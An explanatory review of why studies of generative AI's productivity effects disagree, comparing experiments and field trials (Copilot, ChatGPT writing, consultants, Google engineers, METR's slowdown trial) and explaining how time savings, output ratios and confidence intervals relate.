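# Why field studies of AI productivity effects disagree

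## The conflicting findings and how they can be compared

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code or images in response to instructions in ordinary language. Since 2022, economists and software researchers have tried to measure its productivity effect, which is the change in output per hour or time per task caused by having or using such a tool. Some design a task, give it to all participants and time people with and without AI. Others study people at their own jobs, using company trials, gradual rollouts or computer logs of their work.

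The studies differ on the size of the effect and even on its direction. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, timed freelance programmers on one small coding job, and Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, timed people on short pieces of professional writing. Both reported large time savings. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed customer support staff while their employer introduced an AI assistant, and Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined trials at three large companies. Both found smaller gains. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had programmers work on open-source projects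 they knew well, and found that AI slowed them down. Less than a year later, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, reported that developers who took up coding agents (tools that carry out a whole coding task) more than doubled their commits, which are saved changes to a project.

| Study | Data from | Tool | Workers | Outcome | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
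| Peng and colleagues | May–June 2022 | GitHub Copilot, as autocomplete (suggests the next lines of code) | 95 freelance programmers | Time to finish one set coding task | 55.8% less time |
| Noy and Zhang | January–February 2023 | ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 453 college-educated professionals | Time on a set writing task | About 40% less time |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Before April 2023 | Chat assistant built on GPT-3 | 5,172 customer support staff | Customer issues resolved per hour | 15% more |
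| Cui and colleagues | September 2022–May 2023 | GitHub Copilot, as autocomplete | 4,867 developers at three companies | Completed tasks | 26% more |
| Becker and colleagues | February–June 2025 | Mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | 16 experienced open-source developers | Time per task, over 246 of their own tasks | 19% more time |
| Demirer and colleagues | 2025 to March 2026 | Interactive coding agents such as Claude Code | Agent adopters, from a study of over 100,000 developers | Commits per week | 109% more |

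### Putting the results on one scale

The last column mixes two kinds of quantity. Half of the figures are changes in the time a piece of work takes, and the other half are changes in the amount of work people complete. The two are reciprocals. Someone who needs half the time for each task completes twice as many tasks in an hour, so a 50% saving of time is a 100% gain in output. In general:

output per hour with AI ÷ output per hour without AI = 1 ÷ (time per task with AI ÷ time per task without AI)

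The open-source developers took 1.19 times as long per task with AI, so their output per hour fell by 16% (1 ÷ 1.19 = 0.84). The set coding task took 55.8% less time with Copilot, so output per hour was 2.26 times as high (1 ÷ 0.442 = 2.26). The raw averages of 160.89 minutes without Copilot and 71.17 minutes with it give the same ratio. Professional writing took 60% of the original time with AI, so output per hour was 1.67 times as high (1 ÷ 0.60 = 1.67).

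Words like "faster" make it easy to miss the conversion from time to speed. Peng and colleagues wrote that the Copilot group finished "55.8% faster", meaning that it took 55.8% less time and so worked at 2.26 times the speed. A car that goes 55.8% faster travels at 1.56 times the speed. Becker and colleagues concede in a footnote that calling a change in time a "slowdown", as they do, is "a mild abuse of language", because the word properly refers to a rate.

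This confusion can distort a comparison. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on building software by instructing an AI, puts the three-company result at roughly half of the 55% from the earlier Copilot experiment. That compares a 26% increase in output with a 55% reduction in time per task. Measured as output per hour, the gains are 26% and 126%, so the company result is about a fifth of the earlier one. Measured as time saved per task, the results are 21% and 56%.

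| Study | Output per hour (without AI = 1) | Change in time per unit of work |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 2.26 | 56% less |
| Demirer and colleagues | 2.09 | 52% less |
| Noy and Zhang | 1.67 | 40% less |
| Cui and colleagues | 1.26 | 21% less |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 1.15 | 13% less |
| Becker and colleagues | 0.84 | 19% more |

After conversion, the biggest headline percentage, 109%, is only the second-largest effect, and an autocomplete tool from 2022 has a slightly larger effect than the agents of 2025. Converting time savings into output gains changes large percentages much more than small ones. A 10% saving of time is an 11% gain in output, while a 90% saving is a tenfold increase.

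### What the conversion takes for granted

The arithmetic assumes that people do the same tasks, to the same standard, in the same number of hours, with AI and without it. Becker and colleagues come closest to meeting these conditions. The developers in their study listed the tasks before a simulated coin flip determined which ones allowed AI, so the tool could not change what was on the list. The projects' usual reviewers checked the code.

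A count of commits, by contrast, can rise when the amount of work does not. If a developer with an agent splits the same job into twice as many commits, the count doubles. Becker and colleagues raise this objection to output counts in general, because AI can lead people to write longer code that does the same thing or to submit their work in smaller pieces. People may also take on different work once AI has made some tasks quicker, which is called task substitution. The extra output is then real, but it comes from tasks that nobody would have bothered with before, so the count overstates the value of the hours spent on them.

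The assumption of equal quality does not hold in the writing experiment, where independent graders rated the ChatGPT group's work 18% higher on average. The figure of 1.67 therefore understates the gain for anyone who values better writing. It is unclear by how much, because there is no set way to convert grades into minutes. Peng and colleagues required the code to pass twelve automatic tests and did not examine its quality beyond that.

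Counts of output per developer or per week can mislead because they don't adjust for hours worked. Someone who enjoys a new tool may start programming on Sundays as well, which raises their weekly output without necessarily raising their output per hour.

The customer support figure is already per hour, but it is hard to convert into time. Support staff handle several chats at once, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the 15% gain to three changes: shorter chats, more chats per hour, and a slightly higher share of chats that ended with the problem solved. The "13% less time" in the table is calculated from the 15%, and individual chats may not have become 13% shorter.

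The 109% is an average of individual percentage changes, so a developer who rarely commits code counts as much as one who does so all day. Demirer and colleagues illustrate the problem with two developers. One goes from 1 commit a week to 2, a gain of 100%, and the other goes from 100 to 110, a gain of 10%. Their average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise from 101 to 112, which is only 11%. (The paper's footnote gives 5% because it divides the average gain in commits per person by the total for both.) The less active developers in the paper's data had the larger percentage gains, so the adopters' combined output may have grown by much less than 109%.

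### Comparison groups and margins of error

Every figure in the tables depends on a guess about what the same people would have done without AI. In a randomized trial, researchers assign the tool to people or tasks at random. If there are enough people or tasks, the groups with and without the tool will be similar in everything else, including things no researcher thought to record, so a difference in results is probably due to the tool. Peng, Noy and Cui and their respective co-authors analysed trials that randomized people. Becker and colleagues randomized tasks, so each developer worked both with and without AI.

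The customer support and agent-adoption results come from observational studies, which compare users with non-users, or the same people before and after adoption, without random assignment. Selection effects can distort these comparisons. They arise when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out, or when users differ systematically from non-users. For example, developers are more likely to adopt a coding tool in a busy period. Someone who simply compared their output before and after adoption would mistake the effect of the busy period for an effect of the tool.

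Difference-in-differences is the usual remedy. Suppose that adopters go from 10 commits a week to 16, while similar developers without the tool go from 10 to 12 over the same period. The adopters gained 6 and the others gained 2, so the estimated effect of the tool is the difference of 4 commits a week, or 40% of the starting level. In a rollout, people who don't have the tool yet can serve as the comparison group. The estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, which nobody can check directly. Researchers usually look at whether the two groups changed in parallel before adoption, which can support the assumption but not prove it.

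Even in a perfect comparison, the result depends partly on chance. If the three companies had happened to give Copilot to different employees, the measured gain would have been somewhat different. The standard error is an estimate of how much it would typically vary. Cui and colleagues report a gain of 26.08% with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 20.2 points, in each direction, from about 6% to 46%. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated an interval this way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Because this interval excludes zero, researchers call the result statistically significant at the 5% level.

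The interval for the set coding task is much wider, from 21% to 89% less time, which is equivalent to 1.27 to 9.1 times the output per hour. The interval for the company trials is 1.06 to 1.46 times. These ranges overlap, so much of the gap between the two Copilot results, 2.26 and 1.26, may be due to chance.

Taking a reciprocal also stretches an interval unevenly, as the upper end of 9.1 shows. Working with logarithms avoids this. Becker and colleagues estimate the effect on the logarithm of time, calculate the interval on that scale, and then convert its two ends. On a logarithmic scale, switching from time to output changes only the sign. A time ratio of 1.19 has a logarithm of 0.174, and the corresponding output ratio of 0.84 has a logarithm of minus 0.174.

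For agent adopters, the estimated gain in commits has a standard error of only 2.7 points, which puts the gain between 104% and 114%. The interval is narrow because the number of developers is huge. The estimate could still be wrong if the comparison group was badly chosen or the study counted the wrong thing, because more data of the same kind would repeat the same error.

### How software work turns into numbers

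Four of the six studies concern programmers, partly because programming leaves detailed records. A project's files and their history are kept in a repository, often on GitHub, a website where developers store code and work on it together. A developer records a set of related changes as a commit, with a short description. When a piece of work is ready, the developer opens a pull request to ask others to review the changes and merge them into the main version of the project. The team periodically packages the repository as a release, with a version number and a list of what is new.

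Each of these units contains many of the one before, so researchers have to choose which to count. *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work* (Peng, 2024), the registry entry for the company trials, lists pull requests, commits and builds (a build turns source code into a program that runs) among the primary outcomes. The choice can greatly change the size of the reported effect. Demirer and colleagues found that adopters of interactive agents made 109% more commits and published about 20% more releases, which are 2.09 and about 1.20 on the common scale.

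### Questions on which the studies differ

Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 studies of coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or something close to it. A typical study used about five. Researchers measured even task time in incompatible ways, some with a clock and some with a survey question about whether work felt quicker. The conversion above can't be applied to a survey answer such as "somewhat faster". Wittig et al. judged it infeasible to pool the results statistically, and concluded that one can usually compare the direction of such findings but not their size.

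The studies differ in their tasks and participants as well as their outcomes. The freelancers all wrote the same toy web server from a short description, while the open-source developers fixed bugs and added features in projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The freelancers had about six years of coding experience on average, and the open-source developers had worked on their particular project for about five years. The OECD's review of experiments, *The effects of generative AI on productivity, innovation and entrepreneurship*, concludes that the effect depends on the user's experience and on the task.

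The studies also tested different tools. The data span almost four years, from autocomplete in mid-2022 to agents in March 2026, and no two rows of the first table differ in the tool alone. Comparing the freelancers' gain with the open-source developers' loss means comparing different software, people and work at once.

The studies also differ in what "without AI" means. The freelancers in the control group could search the web and consult programmers' forums. In the writing experiment, between 10% and 20% of the control group used ChatGPT anyway, and a fifth of the people offered it didn't use it. The 40% is therefore the effect of being offered ChatGPT, and probably understates the effect of using it. Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a different developer exactly one year earlier, because they feared that many apparent non-adopters in 2025 were using AI out of public view.

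Studies also differ in who ran them and who published them. *Vibe Coding* notes that evidence on coding tools ranges from peer-reviewed trials to vendors' blog posts and chief executives' remarks on earnings calls. Of the 45 studies Wittig and colleagues reviewed, 26 were peer-reviewed. Companies with a stake in the results also take part in academic research. Three of the four people who wrote up the freelancer experiment worked at Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot. According to MIT Sloan, the companies in the three-company trials designed and ran the experiments themselves, and two of the researchers who analysed the data worked at Microsoft.

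## Experiments with set writing, consulting and coding tasks

In an experiment with a set task, researchers design a short task, give it to every participant and randomly choose who may use AI. They time each participant and score the work using automatic tests or graders who don't know which group it came from.

Giving everyone the same task avoids several of the problems that make AI's effects hard to measure. People with AI can't switch to easier jobs or split one job into several. The researchers know when the work began, and they apply one definition of "finished" to both groups. A common task also removes the random variation in times caused by differences in difficulty between tasks, so a hundred or so participants can be enough to detect a large effect. The drawback is that the result can depend heavily on which task the researchers choose.

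### Professional writing with ChatGPT

Noy and Zhang ran their experiment in early 2023, when only about a third of their participants had ever used ChatGPT. They recruited marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources staff and managers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes from their occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. The researchers offered ChatGPT to half the participants, for the second task only. The other half signed up for an unrelated document editor, so that both groups went through a similar registration.

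On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average and the ChatGPT group took 11 minutes less. If ChatGPT had made no difference, a gap this large would have arisen by chance less than once in a thousand experiments (p < 0.001). Three experienced professionals graded each piece, and the ChatGPT group's grades were 0.45 standard deviations higher. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely the grades are spread.)

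Time and quality are hard to interpret separately, because people can trade one for the other. Noy and Zhang therefore required a fifth of the participants to spend exactly 15 minutes on each task. Grades in this subgroup rose by 0.33 standard deviations with ChatGPT, similar to the main result, but the subgroup was too small for the increase to be statistically significant.

Most people who used ChatGPT handed in its text with little or no editing. In the group with access, 33% reported submitting the first output unedited. Another 53% reported editing it, but they were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in the text. The editing didn't improve grades, since users' work scored no higher than raw ChatGPT output that the researchers had slipped in among the pieces for grading. So the experiment mostly measured how well ChatGPT could do the task by itself, and how long people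 needed to read the instructions and paste in an answer.

### A web server and a logging service

In the 2022 Copilot experiment, Peng and colleagues asked freelancers to write a toy web server, a program that takes the text of a request and returns the text of a reply. The one-page instructions listed the error codes to return, linked to a reference page, and told participants not to worry about real network traffic. Participants could see the twelve tests that the program had to pass. Those who finished within half an hour earned $160, and those who took over two and a half hours earned $20.

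Thirty-five people in each group finished, and the average times cover only them. Each time was measured from when a participant opened the project until the first version that passed every test, so it included any breaks. The job advertisement had told people to expect about an hour at most, but finishers without Copilot averaged 161 minutes, and four of them took more than five hours. The result still holds without those four, but the spread of times helps explain the wide confidence interval.

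Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, started from the web server task and designed one closer to daily work at Google. In the summer of 2024, 96 Google engineers received ten existing files with 474 lines of code. They had to add a service that records messages from a fictional product to Google's internal storage, which meant finding their way around unfamiliar code, changing several files and updating the tests. Half of them switched on three AI features, and the other half switched them off. The features were autocomplete, a tool that adapts pasted code to its new surroundings, and a tool that edits code according to written instructions.

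Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the 114 minutes for those without it. Paradis and colleagues' preferred estimate is 21% less time, or 1.27 times the output per hour. This estimate uses the logarithm of time and adjusts for seniority, daily hours of coding and previous use of AI tools. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more.

Adjusting for differences between groups can matter even in a randomized trial, because chance often leaves small groups uneven. In the AI group, 44% of engineers coded for at least five hours a day, against 28% in the control group, and people who coded that much were faster at the task anyway. The difference in the logarithm of time was statistically significant without adjustment (p = 0.038) but not with the preferred adjustment (p = 0.086). The widely quoted "21% faster" is therefore compatible with either a large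 gain or no gain.

Paradis and colleagues think their estimate is smaller than the one from the web server experiment mainly because they studied Google engineers rather than freelancers of varied experience. That may be right, but the task and the tools also differed, and two experiments aren't enough to tell which of these differences explains the gap. The intervals also overlap, and a true saving of 30% would fit both results.

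### Consulting tasks on either side of the AI's ability

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues directly tested how much the task matters in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The study appeared as a working paper in September 2023 and in the journal *Organization Science* in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026). The participants were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, and the tool was GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

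About half of the consultants worked through 18 small tasks on inventing and launching a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, describing the target customers and writing marketing copy. The researchers expected GPT-4 to be good at these. According to the working paper, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, took about 25% less time and got grades more than 40% higher than those without it.

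The other half had to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet of sales figures and notes from staff interviews. The researchers built this case so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. The spreadsheet seemed to point to one brand, but details in the interviews changed the answer. About 84% of consultants without AI got it right, compared with 60% to 70% of those with AI, depending on whether they had been trained to use it. Overall, access to GPT-4 lowered the share of correct answers by 19 percentage points.

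The firm, the model and the period were the same in both halves of the experiment, so differences in staff or software can't explain why AI helped in one and hurt in the other. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary of the AI's ability "jagged" because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on different sides of it. Their second task shows that such cases exist, but we can't use it to estimate how common they are in consulting, because the researchers deliberately looked for one. The boundary has also moved a long way since 2023, and current models might well solve the second task.

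### Thirteen models on the same tasks

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) compared several generations of AI. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks such as revising a financial report, analysing a product test or making presentation slides. Each participant was randomly assigned one of 13 language models or none. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if an experienced professional graded it at least 5 out of 7.

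Participants with AI made 81% more base pay per minute (p = 0.001), and their grades rose from 3.3 to 3.9. Base pay per task was fixed, so pay per minute measures speed, but averaging it gives extra weight to people who finish very quickly. For example, two people who spend 5 and 25 minutes on a $15 task earn $3.00 and $0.60 a minute. Their average of $1.80 a minute corresponds to finishing in about 8 minutes, but their average time was 15 minutes. The 81% gain therefore doesn't imply the 45% cut in average time that the usual formula would give. Merali's larger figure of 146% includes bonuses, so it also depends on the grade threshold the experiment set for them.

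The gains came mostly from analysis and writing tasks, where AI raised base pay by $0.83 a minute. On tasks that needed other tools, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the rise was $0.18 a minute and not statistically significant (p = 0.48). Participants had only a text chatbot, which could describe the chart but couldn't build it. The coding and office agents of 2026 can operate such tools, so the result for these tasks is weak evidence about those agents' effects.

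Merali also estimates that each year of progress in models cut the time per task by a further 8% (p ≈ 0.04). The calculation dates the group without AI to November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so some of the apparent trend may come from having a chatbot at all rather than from having a newer one. The estimated effect of each tenfold increase in training compute alone was about 6% less time per task, with a wide margin of error (p ≈ 0.31). In an earlier experiment with 300 professional translators, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), Merali found that the same increase in compute improved speed by 12.3%.

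Better models did not lead to better finished work. On the analytical tasks, people without AI scored about 3.5 out of 7, and people with AI scored about 4.3 whichever model they had. The strongest models' answers scored between 5 and 6, or slightly higher, when Merali submitted them unedited. In 2025, people improved the weaker models' drafts but made the stronger models' drafts worse, whereas Noy and Zhang's participants in 2023 had added nothing to ChatGPT's text. An experiment that measures the work of people using AI can therefore miss much of an improvement in the AI itself.

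### Learning an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, January 2026), by two researchers at the AI company Anthropic, reported a coding experiment in which AI gave almost no gain in speed. The 52 developers had 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, which could produce correct code for both programs on request. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

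The AI group finished in roughly 23 minutes, about two minutes sooner than the group without AI. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.391): a gap at least this large would appear in about four out of ten such experiments even if the assistant had no effect. The AI group did significantly worse on the quiz (p = 0.010), especially on questions about finding errors in code. Anthropic gives the average scores as 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points, but the gap in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points.

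With 26 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate gain in speed. The time limit may also have hidden part of any gain. Four people without AI ran out of time on the second program, while everyone with AI finished it. If those four had kept working until they finished, the average time without AI would have been higher.

Screen recordings suggest why the assistant saved little time even though it could have written both programs in moments. Only 16 of 25 participants asked it to write code at all. Many asked for explanations instead, and some spent up to 11 minutes composing their questions. Four people who had the assistant do everything took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Another four, who kept asking the assistant to find their mistakes, took 31 minutes and scored 24%.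 These groups are tiny, and people chose how to work, so the differences may come from the people rather than the method.

The instructions and the pay probably influenced that choice. Participants knew a quiz was coming and earned a flat $150 however long they took. The freelancers who wrote the web server could earn eight times as much by being fast, and nobody tested what they learned.

In an earlier pilot with 20 people, however, the AI group was significantly faster (p = 0.033), and 90% of them finished both programs, compared with 60% of the control group. Recordings showed people without AI struggling with ordinary Python syntax unrelated to Trio. Shen and Tamkin therefore gave everyone syntax hints in the main experiment, and the AI group was no longer significantly faster. The pilot's result may have been partly luck because the sample was so small, but the hints also gave the control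 group some of the help that the assistant had been providing. Both versions are reasonable tests of a coding assistant, and the hints may have determined whether the experiment found a significant gain in speed.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) separates performance during practice from learning, a change that survives a delay and different conditions. Shen and Tamkin measured the loss of comprehension with a quiz given within minutes of the task, so their result reflects what participants understood at that moment. Anthropic acknowledges that this may not predict participants' skill in the longer term.

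### A design tool from 2026

*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) tested Figma Make, a tool that turns written instructions into working designs for apps and websites. All four researchers work for Figma, which sells the tool, though an outside firm recruited and supervised the participants. Fifty designers and 50 product managers, who plan products but don't usually draw them, made three changes to the design of a social media app. They had a picture of the finished result for each change and were timed until a supervisor agreed that their version matched it.

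People with the tool took about 20% less time on average across the three tasks (p = 0.0014), but the savings varied widely. Changing the app to dark colours took 4.5% less time, which was not statistically significant. Adding an option to a menu took 27% less, and creating a comments panel that opens at a click took 32% less. The participants and the tool were the same for all three tasks, and the whole session took well under an hour on average.

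Professional designers saved 17% of their time overall, but this result was borderline (p = 0.049), and a second version of the calculation found no significant saving. Product managers saved 35%. Both figures cover only people who completed the tasks, which makes them harder to compare. Only 56% of product managers finished the comment panel, and access to the tool raised their chance of finishing by 38 percentage points. Many of the product managers who were weakest at design gave up without AI, so the average for that group left them out, while more of them finished with AI and were counted. The true saving for product managers was therefore probably larger than 35%.

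### How the choice of task affects the result

The table sets out the effects on time. It leaves out Merali's experiments, which measured pay per minute or used a different comparison.

| Experiment | Tool | Set task | Time with AI | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | GitHub Copilot, 2022 | Toy web server | 56% less | 21% to 89% less |
| Noy and Zhang | ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | Short professional writing | 40% less | p < 0.001 |
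| Dell’Acqua and colleagues | GPT-4 | Launching a new shoe | 25% less | Statistically significant |
| Paradis and colleagues | Three Google coding features, 2024 | Logging service in existing code | 21% less | 40% less to 3% more |
| Stewart and colleagues | Figma Make, 2026 | Three changes to an app's design | 20% less | p = 0.0014 |
| Shen and Tamkin | Chat assistant with GPT-4o | Two programs with an unfamiliar library | About 8% less | p = 0.391 |

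The savings don't grow with newer tools. The largest comes from the oldest tool, and the second smallest comes from a tool from 2026. The tasks changed along with the tools, so this doesn't show that AI got worse. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) puts the usual saving in writing and coding experiments at 20% to 55%, but stresses that most of these experiments use simple, narrow tasks over a short period. The review finds smaller gains or none in experiments where people classify things with AI's help.

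Noy and Zhang acknowledge that their tasks suited ChatGPT well. The tasks called for clear, persuasive and fairly generic prose. They required no knowledge of a particular company, and the graders didn't check facts. The instructions were also complete enough for participants to paste into the chatbot. Two weeks later, participants who were using ChatGPT in their jobs rated its usefulness at 3.66 out of 5, down from 4.4 in the experiment. About a third of the non-users said it was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or company. Noy and Zhang expect the direct effect on productivity in real jobs to be somewhat smaller than the one they measured.

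Clear instructions matter because writing them is often a large part of the job. Someone has to find out what the client wants, notice conflicting requests, and decide what to leave out. In a set task, the researchers have done all this before timing begins. Figma's participants even had a picture of the answer. If AI speeds up making something more than deciding what to make, an experiment that times only the making will overstate the time saving on the whole job.

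A task also suits AI if it resembles the material that the model learned from. Simple web servers are a common programming exercise, so Copilot's training data probably contained many of them. By contrast, hardly any public code uses Google's internal storage system. The trial where AI slowed developers down required even more context, because they were working on large projects that they knew well and the AI did not. Developers with AI took 56% less time on the web server, 21% less on Google's logging service and 19% more on those projects. The participants and tools also differed, so this pattern suggests that context matters but doesn't measure how much.

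Immediate grading misses problems that appear later. Nobody maintained the toy web server or published the press releases, so an invented fact or a security hole would have had no consequences for the participants unless a grader or an automatic test caught it. In the consulting case about brands, the researchers could count AI's mistakes because they had written the case and knew the answer, but a real client might not discover such a mistake for years.

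Some features of these experiments instead reduce the measured benefit of AI. Participants often had little time to learn the tool. Copilot users watched a one-minute video, and Figma Make users had five minutes to read an introduction. Someone who has used a tool every day for a year may get much more out of it. The chatbots in Merali's experiment lacked abilities that the same companies were already selling. Figma Make sometimes failed to display a design, so its users lost time asking again.

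People also decide for themselves how long to keep trying. Someone without AI may find a task too hard and give up after a few minutes, while someone with AI may see a chance of getting it right and keep going. AI could then lengthen the average time while making the answers much better, and a comparison of times alone would count this as a loss. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025), a trial in which 162 people did four tasks about rules for access to a company's computer systems, addresses this problem. For two of the tasks, the researchers estimated how much more time people without AI would need to reach the accuracy of those with it.

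Participants in the control group may use AI anyway, as some did in the writing experiment, which makes the tool look less effective than it is. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it. A clear warning in the second pilot reduced this only to about 25%, so the researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

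### Why researchers still use set tasks

Realistic tasks would be harder to run and measure. Noy and Zhang needed work that anonymous people in several occupations could do online in half an hour. They considered open-ended research tasks, but checking every factual claim in hundreds of reports would have cost more than they could pay their graders. Peng and colleagues defend the toy web server by arguing that programmers' productivity is otherwise very hard to measure. With this task, the researchers can tell to the minute when a program first passed all twelve tests.

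The fixed task also makes the outcome comparable. At work, task substitution can raise the number of finished jobs, and a company can change its deadlines, staff or review standards in the same month it introduces the tool. None of this can happen inside a half-hour experiment. Researchers can also change one thing at a time, as Merali did with the model and Dell’Acqua and colleagues did with the task. Company trials rarely allow that, because few employers would give a tenth of their staff an outdated chatbot or assign their consultants a case that the software is likely to get wrong.

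A result from a set task can be correct and still be a poor forecast for a whole job. If AI saves time on only one kind of task, and people keep doing the same mix of work:

time saved on the whole job = share of working time spent on that kind of task × time saved on the task

Suppose a developer spends a quarter of the week on small, self-contained programs like the web server, and AI cuts the time for these by 56% but has no effect on other work. The week's work then takes 14% less time, which is a 16% gain in output per hour. A company could measure a 16% gain across all the developer's work while the experiment measured 126% on the one task, and both would be right. The experiment can't show how much of a developer's time goes to such tasks, and that share may grow once AI makes them faster.

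## The 2025 trial in which AI slowed experienced developers

Becker and colleagues measured AI's effect on developers' own work rather than on a set task. They ran their trial in early 2025 at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do.

### How the trial worked

The researchers looked for regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. They asked their professional contacts, advertised on Reddit and wrote to people they found on GitHub. Fifty-one people filled in a first survey, and the results cover 16 of them. Their projects included scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and a compiler for the programming language Haskell. The developers had made an average of 1,500 commits to their project, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

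Each developer listed tasks such as fixing bugs and adding features, and where possible split any that would take more than about two hours. They then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The coin flips then determined that developers could use AI on 136 tasks but not on the other 110.

One task was to fix a function that splits text into sentences, which treated each exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin flip assigned the task to be done without AI, and the developer finished it in 24 minutes.

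When a task allowed AI, the developer could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and an agent that can search and edit a project's files, usually with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR supplied Cursor subscriptions and gave everyone basic training during a half-hour call. On the other tasks, developers could use search engines but no generative AI.

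The developers worked through their lists in any order and usually recorded their screens. They reported how long they worked on each task before opening a pull request and how long they spent on corrections after the review, excluding any days spent waiting for the reviewer. The average task took two hours.

### From a raw gap of 34% to an estimate of 19%

The researchers wanted to estimate the percentage change in time caused by allowing AI:

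S = (mean time with AI allowed ÷ mean time with AI disallowed) − 1

S would be −50% if AI halved the time and +100% if AI doubled it. The raw averages give +34%, but the tasks that allowed AI seem to have been somewhat harder. Before the coin flips, developers forecast that these tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. A difference this small easily arises by chance (p = 0.28), but it still inflates the raw gap. Dividing 1.34 by 116/106 gives 1.22, so harder tasks account for roughly a third of the 34%.

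The main estimate adjusts for difficulty with a regression, a method that estimates the effect of one thing while holding others constant:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + ε

Here AI is 1 if the task allowed it and 0 if it didn't, and ε stands for everything else that made a task quick or slow. The coefficient β is the difference in log completion time between AI-allowed and AI-disallowed tasks with the same forecast difficulty. As a proportional change in time, this is S = e^β − 1. The estimate of β is about 0.174, so S is about 19%. The standard error of β is about 0.08, so the 95% confidence interval for S runs from 2% to 39% more time.

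Adjusting for the forecasts could introduce bias if the treatment affected them, but developers made them before the coin flip. The forecasts also predicted task times well, so including them removes much of the random variation. Becker and colleagues found similar slowdowns with several other versions of the regression.

### What developers and experts expected

Almost nobody expected the slowdown, even though the researchers had described the trial in detail to experts in economics and machine learning and paid them for accurate predictions.

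| Who made the estimate | Change in time with AI | Output per hour (without AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts | 39% less | 1.64 |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less | 1.61 |
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% less | 1.32 |
| Developers, after the trial | 20% less | 1.25 |
| Measured result | 19% more | 0.84 |

Some experts did expect the setting to limit the gains. They reasoned that experienced maintainers already work efficiently, or that AI has trouble navigating large projects, according to AI Engineer's summary of a talk by Joel Becker.

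The developers were much better at predicting how long their tasks would take than how AI would affect those times. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with actual times when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't (1 would be a perfect linear relationship, and 0 none). They also had some idea of where AI would help most. It didn't slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown was larger on tasks where they expected smaller savings. So they ranked the tasks fairly well but were too optimistic about nearly all of them.

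The 24% and 20% figures come from different questions. Beforehand, developers estimated minutes for each task. Afterwards, they gave a single answer in an exit survey about all their tasks, some finished weeks earlier. The small drop is therefore weak evidence about whether they learned from experience. Even so, after many hours of using AI, they still believed it had saved them time. One reason may be that they never did the same task both ways, so they could only guess how long an AI-assisted task would have taken without AI.

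The developers may also have mistaken ease for speed. One told the researchers that working with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, which Sean Goedecke takes as circumstantial evidence that it made the work easier. Some may have accepted slower work in exchange for less effort, but that wouldn't explain why they thought AI made them faster. Surveys that ask workers to estimate their own productivity gains depend on the same kind of judgement.

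### Where the time went

METR had programmers watch 128 of the screen recordings and label what the developer was doing, to within about ten seconds. The researchers then excluded recordings with technical faults or cheating, and those whose length differed from the reported time by more than 20%. That left 74 tasks and 84 hours of video.

When developers used AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and reading or searching for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, about 4% waiting for the AI, and additional time writing prompts. In a two-hour task, that is about 11 minutes of review and cleanup and 5 minutes of waiting. A 19% slowdown adds about 19 minutes to a task that would take 101 minutes without AI, bringing it to two hours.

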